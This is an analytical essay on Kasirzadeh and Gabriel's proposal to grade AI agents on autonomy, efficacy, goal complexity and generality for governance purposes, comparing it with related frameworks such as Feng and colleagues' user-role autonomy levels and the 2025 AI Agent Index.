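# Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-dimensional profiles of AI agents for governance

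## The proposal: four graded scales for AI agents

The industry now commonly uses "AI agent" loosely to mean a software system that acts toward a goal instead of only answering questions. An agent might book a trip, write and run code, or drive a car. Most recent agents consist of a large language model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to carry out its plans. The label covers both a program that places stones on a simulated Go board and one that moves money between bank accounts, so a rule written for "AI agents" as a class treats the two alike.

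In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that applying identical standards to very different systems puts needless barriers in front of the weak ones and leaves dangerous gaps in the oversight of the strong ones. For example, a financial adviser that can only recommend trades needs different oversight from one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Existing schemes such as the EU AI Act sort systems by overall risk, and they think these schemes would work better with a clearer view of how agents differ. They define an AI agent as a system that takes complex, consequential, goal-directed action with limited external control, and they rate each system from 0 to 5 on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The four ratings make up the system's "agentic profile".

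Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind in London. Kasirzadeh did part of the research as visiting faculty at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Schmidt Sciences, one of her funders, also lists her in its *Fellows Community* directory as a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. This proposal for regulating AI agents therefore comes in good part from inside a company that builds them.

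Kasirzadeh and Gabriel posted their paper on 30 April 2025. A revised version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), appeared online in Nature on 12 August 2026. The abstracts differ mainly in the last sentence. In 2025 they offered developers, policymakers and the public an "opportunity to develop governance approaches"; in the Nature abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, a site that collects governance research, they offer "guidance for effective AI governance". The definition of an agent also changed. The 2025 definition requires action "across multiple domains", which would exclude a program that only plays Go, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile one. According to 凤凰网科技's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng, the Nature version has "one or more domains" and keeps the four dimensions.

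### Seven definitions, four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel identified the four properties by looking for what recurs across seven computer science definitions of an agent, rather than deriving them from a theory of agency. The oldest definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser added persistence over time and the pursuit of the system's "own agenda". Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires an agent to act autonomously to meet its design objectives.

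The other four date from 2023 and 2024, when language models had become the usual core of an agent. Park and colleagues describe simulated characters that plan their day and remember the previous day. Huang and colleagues require an agent to perceive, plan and execute. Masterman and colleagues restrict the term to systems powered by language models. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

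Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goal-directedness in all seven definitions, though some of their readings are generous. Russell and Norvig's sentence mentions no goal, for example, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count its reference to acting through effectors as evidence of one. The case for generality is weaker. They admit that it is not explicit in every definition, and they support it mainly by pointing to the long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence and the need to forecast a system's impact. These are sensible reasons for a regulator to record how general a system is. But they hardly show that generality is one of the "core constitutive properties" of agency, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call all four, since a Go program seems no less of an agent for playing only Go.

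Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have a human-like mind. A robot that finds its way around a room and does complex work there can qualify without having anything like a person's beliefs about the room. Many philosophers have a stricter view, which ties agency to intentions and so to beliefs and desires. Dropping that requirement is useful in governance because an inspector can grade what a system does without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind.

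### Autonomy and the driving levels

Autonomy has several senses in philosophy, including freedom from constraint and the range of actions open to someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They base their levels on the Society of Automotive Engineers' *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving systems into six levels. They replace the standard's driver with a principal, meaning the person, group or system on whose behalf the agent acts and who may direct or control it.

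| Level | Driving automation | Autonomy of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the human performs all driving tasks | A.0, none: acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | Driver assistance: a single automated function | A.1, restricted: does one automated task; all else happens under the principal's direct oversight |
| 2 | Partial: combined functions, driver stays engaged | A.2, partial: does a range of automated tasks; principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
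| 3 | Conditional: does all the driving under certain conditions, driver ready to take over | A.3, intermediate: does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
| 4 | High: does all the driving under specific conditions, with no driver intervention | A.4, high: does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; principal oversees it outside them |
| 5 | Full: does all the driving under all conditions | A.5, full: does all tasks without oversight or control |

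The two columns match well at the ends but less well in the middle, where the car's level depends on the driving conditions and the agent's level depends on how much of the work it does. A Level 3 car does all the driving when conditions allow, but the driver must be ready to step in. An A.3 agent does most of its tasks and refers critical decisions to its principal.

Driving is also a single activity with known parts, so "all tasks" has a fairly fixed meaning for a car. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so assessors must decide which tasks count before they can use "the majority of tasks" to separate A.3 from A.2. Two assessors with different lists could assign different levels to the same system.

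Level 5 driving automation is a natural goal for a carmaker, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5, the top level of autonomy, undesirable because it means the principal has lost control. They make an exception only where the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited.

Like the other three, this scale is ordinal, so its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. An A.4 system is more autonomous than an A.3 system, but the step between them need not equal the step from A.1 to A.2. This causes no problems when comparing levels on a single scale, but it matters for efficacy.

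### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, adjusted for how consequential that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade these two factors separately and then combine the grades.

Impact within the environment has four grades. An observation-only system cannot change its environment. A system with minor impact can take few actions, or its actions typically have local and temporary effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel relabel this grade "constrained" in the matrix. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting change, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

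An agent's environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output and decide whether to act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles objects without human help, and some consequences may be irreversible.

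| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no formula for these values, but the number in every cell outside the observation-only column can be calculated by adding an impact score and an environment score. Constrained impact scores 1, intermediate 2 and comprehensive 3. A simulated environment scores 0, a mediated one 1 and a physical one 2.

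A robot with a small repertoire of movements is a constrained agent in a physical environment, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3. An agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment also scores 3 (2 + 1), because one step up in impact offsets one step down in environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this pair to show how the setting can amplify limited capabilities. They do not discuss a third combination at E.3, comprehensive control of a simulation (3 + 0). A system that fully controls a resettable game world therefore shares a level with a weak robot working among people. A regulator who applied physical safety rules at E.3 would cover both, but would presumably want to cover only the robot.

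The observation-only column is an exception to the pattern. Addition would give 0, 1 and 2, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel enter E.0 throughout because a system that cannot act has no direct causal influence anywhere. They also write that an entity unable to influence its environment is not an agent, so E.0 marks the edge of the category, although they use the term observation-only "AI agent" in their table.

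Multiplication would produce the zeros without a special exception, but it would change other comparisons. If the environments counted as 1, 2 and 3, the constrained physical agent would score 3 and the intermediate mediated one 4, so they would no longer tie. Because the grades are ordinal, choosing between the two rules requires a judgement about how much danger a physical setting adds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the values as heuristics for use before deployment. They say that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses, and suggest speed of action, scale and reversibility as possible additions. They want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to help make these refinements. The weights may already have changed in the Nature version. 凤凰网科技 reports that an agent with medium control in a physical environment can equal one with high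 control in a simulated environment. In the 2025 matrix those two are E.4 and E.3, if "high" means comprehensive, so either the revision changed a value or the reporter paraphrased loosely.

A harder problem is that the matrix's three types of environment (simulated, mediated and physical) have no clear place for direct digital action, which is what most of the new language-model agents are for. The trading agent in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example sends its orders straight to the market. No person stands in between, so the environment is not mediated as they define it. It is not physical either, because the agent touches no tangible object, and it is not simulated, because the money is real. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) had described this kind of case a few months earlier in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a Georgetown University workshop report that lists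 Gabriel among its authors. They observed that a bot confined to the internet can still hire people or order goods for delivery, and that purely digital acts can do serious harm, as cybercrime does.

### Goal complexity and generality

Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the system can pursue. Turning off a light is simpler than setting the right interest rate for a national economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a maze to explain the difference. A goal gets more complex as the path to it grows longer, as each junction offers more choices, and as more actions have to run in parallel. Competing criteria also add complexity, so a search drone that must cover the most ground while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a more complex goal than one that must only cover ground. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity, including plan length, but don't settle on one.

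Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which the system works effectively. For this scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on *Levels of AGI*, a paper in which Morris and colleagues graded AI systems by both breadth and skill.

| Level | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | GC.0: no goal, hence not an agent | G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | GC.1: one goal, pursued fairly directly | G.1: one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives |
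| 2 | GC.2: one goal, reached through a more complex sequence of actions | G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | GC.3: a complex goal broken into subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | G.3: several task domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | GC.4: many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard in themselves | G.4: the majority of human cognitive task domains |
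| 5 | GC.5: all of the above, plus generating its own goals without bound and interpreting underspecified objectives | G.5: all human cognitive tasks in all domains |

Goal complexity and generality often rise together, but an agent can be high on one and low on the other. 凤凰网科技 gives the examples of a system that manages the world's air traffic, which has extremely complex goals within one narrow field, and a simple household assistant, which does basic tasks in many parts of daily life.

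Some of the steps are uneven. GC.5 combines two very different abilities, interpreting underspecified objectives and generating goals without limit. Any chatbot does the first when a user types a vague request, but a system that did the second would be much stranger. An assessor who sees only the first has to guess whether GC.4 is right. On the generality scale, the gap between G.3 and G.4 is so wide that a system that handles a few dissimilar domains and one that handles nearly half of the cognitive tasks people do both rate G.3. The top two levels also count only cognitive tasks, so a robot that learned to cook, clean and lay bricks would gain little on the scale from those skills.

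### Earlier accounts of graded agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were not the first to grade agency instead of drawing a line around it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
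- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built for a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions reach far ahead

Chan and colleagues deliberately left autonomy off their list because they think the word conflates distinct phenomena. Many factory robots, for example, work for long periods without an operator, but only within the factory and only on the intended product. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency.

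Kasirzadeh and Gabriel restore autonomy and give causal impact its own scale, efficacy. This usefully separates how closely someone supervises a system from how much the system can do. It also means that human involvement can lower a system's profile twice. It lowers autonomy because a principal has to stay engaged, and efficacy because a person has to carry out whatever the system proposes. With an ordinary chatbot, the same person usually does both.

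Shavit and colleagues came closer to the later scheme. They define a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can adaptably reach complex goals in complex settings with little direct supervision. Its four components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Goal complexity covers both how hard the goals are and how wide a range of them the system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two and make the range its own scale, generality. Shavit and colleagues had treated generality as conceptually distinct from agenticness. They had also said that agenticness is not tied to physicality, though physical consequences can raise the risks. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 paper, a physical setting raises efficacy.

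Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat the environment differently from Shavit and colleagues, focusing on what people stand to lose there rather than on how difficult it can be to act in. An agentic profile is therefore partly a risk rating, which agenticness was not. The 2024 workshop report by Toner and colleagues is closer to the OpenAI list, with goal complexity, environment complexity, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action.

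The most similar proposal comes from philosophy. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system an "agency profile", which is its position on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). The article was already forthcoming in February 2024, according to a university notice, FAU's *Two new publications by Leonard Dung* (2024). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Dung in a footnote, among philosophers who hold that agency necessarily involves intention based on states like beliefs and desires. This is odd, because on Dung's account even a bacterium is a minimal agent, and a system can be an agent without any intentionality.

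The shared terms do not always mean the same thing. For Dung, autonomy includes starting to act without a prompt and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge, but the A.0 to A.5 definitions include neither. Dung also holds that a language model that only outputs text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a human has to carry out any action. The mediated row of the 2025 matrix, however, covers the effects such a model has through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also drop intentionality, treat planning as part of goal complexity and add generality.

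Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's most practical change is to number the levels, which lets a regulator write a threshold such as "A.4 and above" into a rule. Chan et al., Shavit et al. and Toner et al. describe what makes a system more agentic and give examples, and Dung mostly distinguishes minimal from higher degrees, but none of them offers such a threshold.

Unlike the 2025 paper, Dung gives a condition for calling one system more agentic than another overall. The first must be at least equal to the second on every dimension and higher on some. If each system leads on a different dimension, neither ranks higher overall. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's use of ordinal scales points toward the same position, because the scales have no common unit that would allow an A.4 to be added to a G.2.

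## Four systems profiled: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems. AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. ChatGPT-3.5 is the original ChatGPT, which could converse and write code but had no tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Anthropic's language model, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the version with tools, which can control a browser and operate other software. Waymo is a self-driving car. The table shows each system's ratings and the main reason for each rating.

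| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games and fix technical problems | E.1: acts only on a simulated board, within the rules of Go | GC.2: one goal, winning, through a complex series of moves | G.1: plays only Go |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2: composes answers alone, but people start each task and check the output | E.2: influences what people think and decide, but needs them for any action in the world | GC.3: responds sensibly to many complicated requests | G.3: gives advice, finds information, translates and more |
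| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3: carries out long series of actions without direct supervision | E.3: acts mostly through people, but also directly through software | GC.4: coordinates several objectives over longer series of actions | G.3: combines language, computer operation and analysis |
| Waymo | A.4: drives without human control, though it may ask for help in unusual cases | E.4: acts physically on traffic, with effects that are hard or impossible to reverse | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning routes and obeying traffic rules | G.2: does the bundle of tasks that make up driving |

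Some of these reasons fit their levels loosely. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, which means that a system can break a complex goal into subgoals. But they also write that it lacks the reasoning to do this once a request gets complex enough, so GC.2 would be about as defensible as GC.3.

Both language models are now dated. ChatGPT-3.5 is from 2022, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet control of a computer in 2024. The Nature version still profiles the same four systems, 凤凰网科技 reports. The ratings therefore demonstrate the method but are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They also show how quickly a profile can change. With tools and better reasoning, Claude rates one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that memory, new tools or a rollout to hundreds of millions of users can change an agent's profile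 even when the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

### Six comparisons

凤凰网科技 concludes from the four profiles that agents can't be placed on a single line from "less agent" to "more agent", and mentions two pairs in support. If they could, one number per system would be enough to rank any two of them. All six pairs are easy to check with Dung's condition, which ranks one system above another if the first is at least equal on every scale and higher on at least one.

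| Pair | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | Claude is higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity; they tie on generality | Claude above |
| Claude and AlphaGo | Claude is higher on efficacy, goal complexity and generality; they tie on autonomy | Claude above |
| Waymo and AlphaGo | Waymo is higher on all four | Waymo above |
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT | AlphaGo is higher on autonomy, ChatGPT on the other three | No order |
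| Waymo and ChatGPT | Waymo is higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, ChatGPT on generality | No order |
| Waymo and Claude | Waymo is higher on autonomy and efficacy, Claude on generality; they tie on goal complexity | No order |

Three of the six pairs of systems cannot be ranked, so a single scale cannot order all four systems if the ratings are right. Claude's rank above AlphaGo also depends on a borderline autonomy rating. AlphaGo makes every decision during a game, but it gets A.3 instead of A.4 because people have to start and end the games and deal with technical problems. A Waymo car gets A.4, although it also waits for someone to request a ride. If AlphaGo were rated A.4, Claude would no longer rank above it, and four of the six pairs would be unranked.

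Adding up the levels would hide these differences. The totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo. These totals rank the systems but don't show that the dimensions rank them differently. Waymo and Claude look nearly equal, although a Waymo car can run someone over and Claude can be used in almost any office job.

The totals also depend on the assumption that the levels are evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. If the step from G.2 to G.3 is so large that G.3 should count as 5 points, Claude scores 15 and overtakes Waymo. If the step from A.2 to A.3 is so large that A.3 should count as 7 points, AlphaGo scores 11 and overtakes ChatGPT. Both changes keep the levels in order, so they fit the scales as well as the original numbers do. But no respacing could put ChatGPT above Claude, because Claude's level is at least as high as ChatGPT's on every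 scale. The three ordered pairs are therefore the only rankings that don't depend on how the levels are spaced.

### Whether four scales are needed

The four profiles show that one scale is too few, but they are weak evidence that four are needed. Efficacy ranks the systems in the order AlphaGo, ChatGPT, Claude, Waymo. Goal complexity gives the same order, except that Claude and Waymo tie. The two scales never rank a pair in opposite ways, so either could be dropped without changing any of the six pairwise comparisons. Both could even be dropped together, because autonomy and generality alone produce the same three ordered pairs and the same three unordered ones.

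A sample of four systems could not have shown more than this. By Hiraguchi's theorem, a standard result about partial orders, two rankings can reproduce any pattern of ordered and unordered pairs among four items. Only a set of eight or more items can have a pattern that requires four rankings.

The case for keeping all four scales therefore has to come from other systems. The Nature version reportedly contrasts an air-traffic system with a simple household assistant. This separates goal complexity from generality, as Waymo and ChatGPT already do, but it doesn't separate goal complexity from efficacy, because a system that manages the world's air traffic has both very complex goals and a great deal of power over physical events.

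AI agents that search for mathematical proofs are a better test. They typically write each step in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks whether the step is valid. One such system, Hilbert, repeatedly breaks difficult claims into smaller ones, and another, MMAT, explicitly tracks which tasks depend on which (*Turing Agent*, 2026). These agents now do research, and one of them, AxiomProver, solved Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). OpenAI went much further by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) put the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

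Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate proof agents, but a goal complexity of GC.4 seems right for a system that has to sequence many subgoals, some of them very hard. If its operators confine it to the proof software, it changes only files that they can reset, so its efficacy is E.1, like AlphaGo's. ChatGPT-3.5 has simpler goals (GC.3) but higher efficacy (E.2), so the two scales rank these systems in opposite orders.

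Efficacy and goal complexity are different properties, although the original four examples don't show this. A robot vacuum cleaner would rate E.3 on efficacy, for limited action in a physical environment, while pursuing a far simpler goal than the agent that writes proofs. That agent would rate only E.2 even if its environment counted as mediated because mathematicians read the proofs.

There is also an engineering reason to expect the properties to vary independently. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, traces them to different parts of an agent. Autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, for example whether a coding agent has to ask permission before each step. Goal complexity depends on the underlying model and its memory, and the range of available actions depends on the tools. A developer can change any one of these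 without changing the others. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly vary an AI agent's autonomy between hypothetical scenarios while holding its efficacy, goal complexity and generality fixed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect more overlap. They think better reasoning may raise autonomy and goal complexity together, since an agent that can plan around an obstacle needs to ask for help less often. This is compatible with Stein's account, because two properties that tend to rise together, like height and weight, can still be worth recording separately.

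### Two doubtful efficacy ratings

AlphaGo's efficacy rating of E.1 is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define an agent's capability within an environment as its control over outcomes there, and they credit AlphaGo with "complete mastery" of Go. That sounds like comprehensive impact, which is rated E.3 in a simulated environment. They rate its impact as constrained because it can affect only the result of the game and cannot change the rules. But they rate a Waymo car's impact as intermediate, even though it can't change traffic laws either.

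One of their footnotes offers a possible defence by proposing to measure impact by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's available actions could affect what it later observes. Empowerment depends on which moves the rules allow, not on skill. AlphaGo and a beginner facing the same opponent would have the same empowerment, so AlphaGo's mastery would be no reason to raise its efficacy. But control over outcomes, the phrase in the main text, clearly includes skill.

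E.1 is still the more sensible rating as a guide to risk. E.3 would put a Go program on the same level as a language model that can operate a computer. This problem comes from the matrix, which assigns E.3 to full control of any simulation, however harmless. Moving AlphaGo to E.3 would leave all six comparisons unchanged, but AlphaGo would then rank above ChatGPT on efficacy and below it on goal complexity. So even the agreement between those two scales depends partly on a questionable rating.

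Claude's E.3 rating raises a bigger difficulty because it describes Claude's conversations better than its tool use. E.3 is the value for intermediate impact in a mediated environment, but submitting a form in a browser or sending a command to another program fits none of the matrix's three environments, for the same reasons that the trading agent's orders don't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly acknowledge this when they write that Claude acts "primarily" in a mediated environment but can also shape the world more directly.

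Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. By those criteria, much live software is similar to the physical world. Nobody can take back a payment sent to a fraudster, and Stein notes that agents have already deleted live databases by mistake. If digital actions counted as physical, Claude would be at E.4, the same level as Waymo, if its impact were rated intermediate, and would stay at E.3 if its impact were rated constrained. Other digital actions, such as editing a file that has a backup, are closer to actions in a simulation. A single new "digital" row would therefore group very different risks together.

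This gap affects a large and growing share of what agents do. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something outside the agent, by editing files or sending emails for example, rose from 27% to 65% of use. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Stein measured use by downloads and could not see how often people ran the tools, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of the exact share.

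The same study captures differences between digital agents that the 2025 matrix misses. It separates tools that only read data from tools that act, and narrow tools from those that give access to a whole browser or computer. It also grades the stakes by how consequential decisions are in the occupations a tool supports, rating software testing low, building websites medium and financial trading high. Occupation is a rough proxy, since an agent that tests software could do serious damage if it had access to the wrong server. Still, these distinctions could give digital action its own set of levels if they were combined with reversibility, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already suggest adding.

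### One scale built on the user's role

The best argument for a single scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades autonomy, a narrower property than agenticness. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates them with one imaginary agent given the same request at every level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer also stay the same.

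| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and runs the project; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
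| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password, help with an obstacle or approval for a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

The example is a good argument for treating autonomy as a design choice. A very capable agent can sit at L1 because its developer wants people to stay in charge, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. The A.0 to A.5 levels blur this because they are defined by the share of tasks a system "can" perform, which mixes what it is able to do with what it is allowed to do. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) accordingly class that scale as based on task performance and Feng's as based on the user's role. They group the OECD's scale with Feng's. The OECD's four levels run from a system that only makes recommendations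 to one that acts with no human involvement.

However, the method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring the levels depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a user helps in later rounds, first with approvals and then with more and more input, until it passes. Its level depends on how much help it needed. Two agents with identical rules about when to consult the user can therefore get different levels because one has a better model. Harder tasks would also lower an agent's level without any change in its design. Checking when the agent stops to consult the user, whether or not it succeeds, would be closer to their definition.

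Designers need to know the user's role to decide which controls to build, and users need to know it to tell whether they have to watch the agent, answer its questions or simply wait. It also helps in assembling teams of agents, since a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses the five levels to grade autonomy and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

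The scale is much less informative about what could go wrong. Feng and colleagues give L5 both to Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and to The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes research papers. They also describe an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. They say it has high autonomy but low "agency", the capacity to carry out intentions, and they treat the two as properties that governance can adjust separately. In an agentic profile, the calculator agent would be high on autonomy and low on efficacy. Their scale also leaves out how many fields an agent can work in and how hard its plans are to check.

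Even on autonomy, agents one level apart can pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve". Partly for this reason, they suggest "autonomy certificates" instead of regulation by level alone. An outside body would issue each certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool that can alter a database would have to renew the certificate, even if the user's role stayed the same.

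## The AI Agent Index: the scales used as an entry test

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the four dimensions to decide which systems to include in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a public catalogue of AI agents. They screened 95 candidates as they stood at the end of 2025 and kept 30: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. For each system, they filled in 45 fields, including price and emergency stop.

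Every product had to meet four agency criteria, which draw on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Feng and colleagues, and the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues.

| Criterion | What the product must be able to do | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do most tasks independently, with the principal's input on critical decisions (the A.3 definition) | At least L2 on the scale based on the user's role |
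| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective, such as "make money", by planning and breaking it into subgoals | Reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its environment substantially through tools, instead of only conversing | Write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools |
| Generality | Handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks | None beyond the definition |

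A product also needed one sign of real-world impact, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose.

Only the autonomy criterion takes its wording from a numbered level. The index replaces efficacy with "environmental interaction", which a product satisfies if it can change things on a computer, regardless of how much is at stake. This avoids the efficacy matrix's trouble with digital action, but an agent with write access to a disposable virtual machine and one with access to a company's payroll both qualify.

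The tool-call test is easy to apply but crude. An agent that opens a file, corrects a typo and saves the file has made three calls without pursuing a complex goal. Another agent might do a day's work in a single call that runs a long program.

### The four profiled systems at the gate

To enter the Index, a product must reach a pass mark on each of the four scales, so a very high level on one can't make up for a low level on another. Pass marks suit ordinal scales because, unlike a total, they depend only on the order of the levels. But the result is only a yes or no, so the test doesn't distinguish A.3 from A.5 among products that qualify, or a system that narrowly misses one mark from one that misses all four.

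Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools clearly meets all the agency criteria. AlphaGo meets only the autonomy criterion. ChatGPT-3.5 falls short on autonomy, at A.2, and also fails on goal complexity and environmental interaction, because without tools it can neither make three tool calls nor write to a computer. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goal complexity at GC.3, the level for breaking a goal into subgoals. The practical tests for goal complexity and environmental interaction overlap because both check for access to tools.

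A Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four profiled agents, but it would not qualify for the index because Staufer and colleagues exclude agents that work in a single domain. Their tests for tool calls and write access also make little sense for a car.

Excluding Waymo is reasonable for an index meant to compare similar products in depth, since questions about how an agent identifies itself to websites don't apply to a car. The exclusion also doesn't imply that Waymo is safe. But a law with the same entry test would exempt Waymo, the only one of the four systems that directly moves a heavy object among people. It would also give developers a reason to stay just below one of the thresholds, for example by limiting a powerful agent to a single profession.

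An agent needs to meet only one of the impact criteria in the same Index, rather than all of them. A law that required only one criterion could cover Waymo for its efficacy alone.

### A threshold that keeps the grades

An entry test doesn't have to replace the grades. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a test followed by a profile. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that pass then get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions:

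- environmental interaction
- goal-directed behaviour
- temporal coherence, meaning consistent operation over time with the help of memory
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy

A standard robot vacuum cleaner passes Bent's test. Bent grades it at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals, but at the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it works unattended and remembers its map. A simple chatbot fails. A Waymo car would presumably pass because the test doesn't require breadth, so a law using this test would avoid the gap that the Index's rule would leave.

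Bent's dimensions are less useful for judging danger. Environmental interaction measures how sophisticated a system's actions are, but no dimension measures what people stand to lose. One example of threshold-level autonomy, an automated trading system that operates within strict limits, could still lose a great deal of money.

The entry test is also not entirely clear about whether a system must learn. Bent rules out static expert systems partly because they don't learn, although learning isn't one of the three requirements. The vacuum cleaner passes the test even though it can't improve with experience either.

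### Autonomy inside the Index

Once a product is in the Index, Staufer and colleagues grade only its autonomy, using the five levels from Feng and colleagues. They don't grade efficacy, goal complexity or generality, so none of the 30 products has a full agentic profile.

| Type of product | Typical autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3 | The agent performs one set of actions, then waits for the next message |
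| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to steer once the agent starts |
| Business platforms, during design | L1 to L2 | The user sets the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help |
| Business platforms, after deployment | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody involved |

A single product can span several levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranges from L1, when it only plans, to L4, when the user switches on automatic approval, so a single rating would be misleading.

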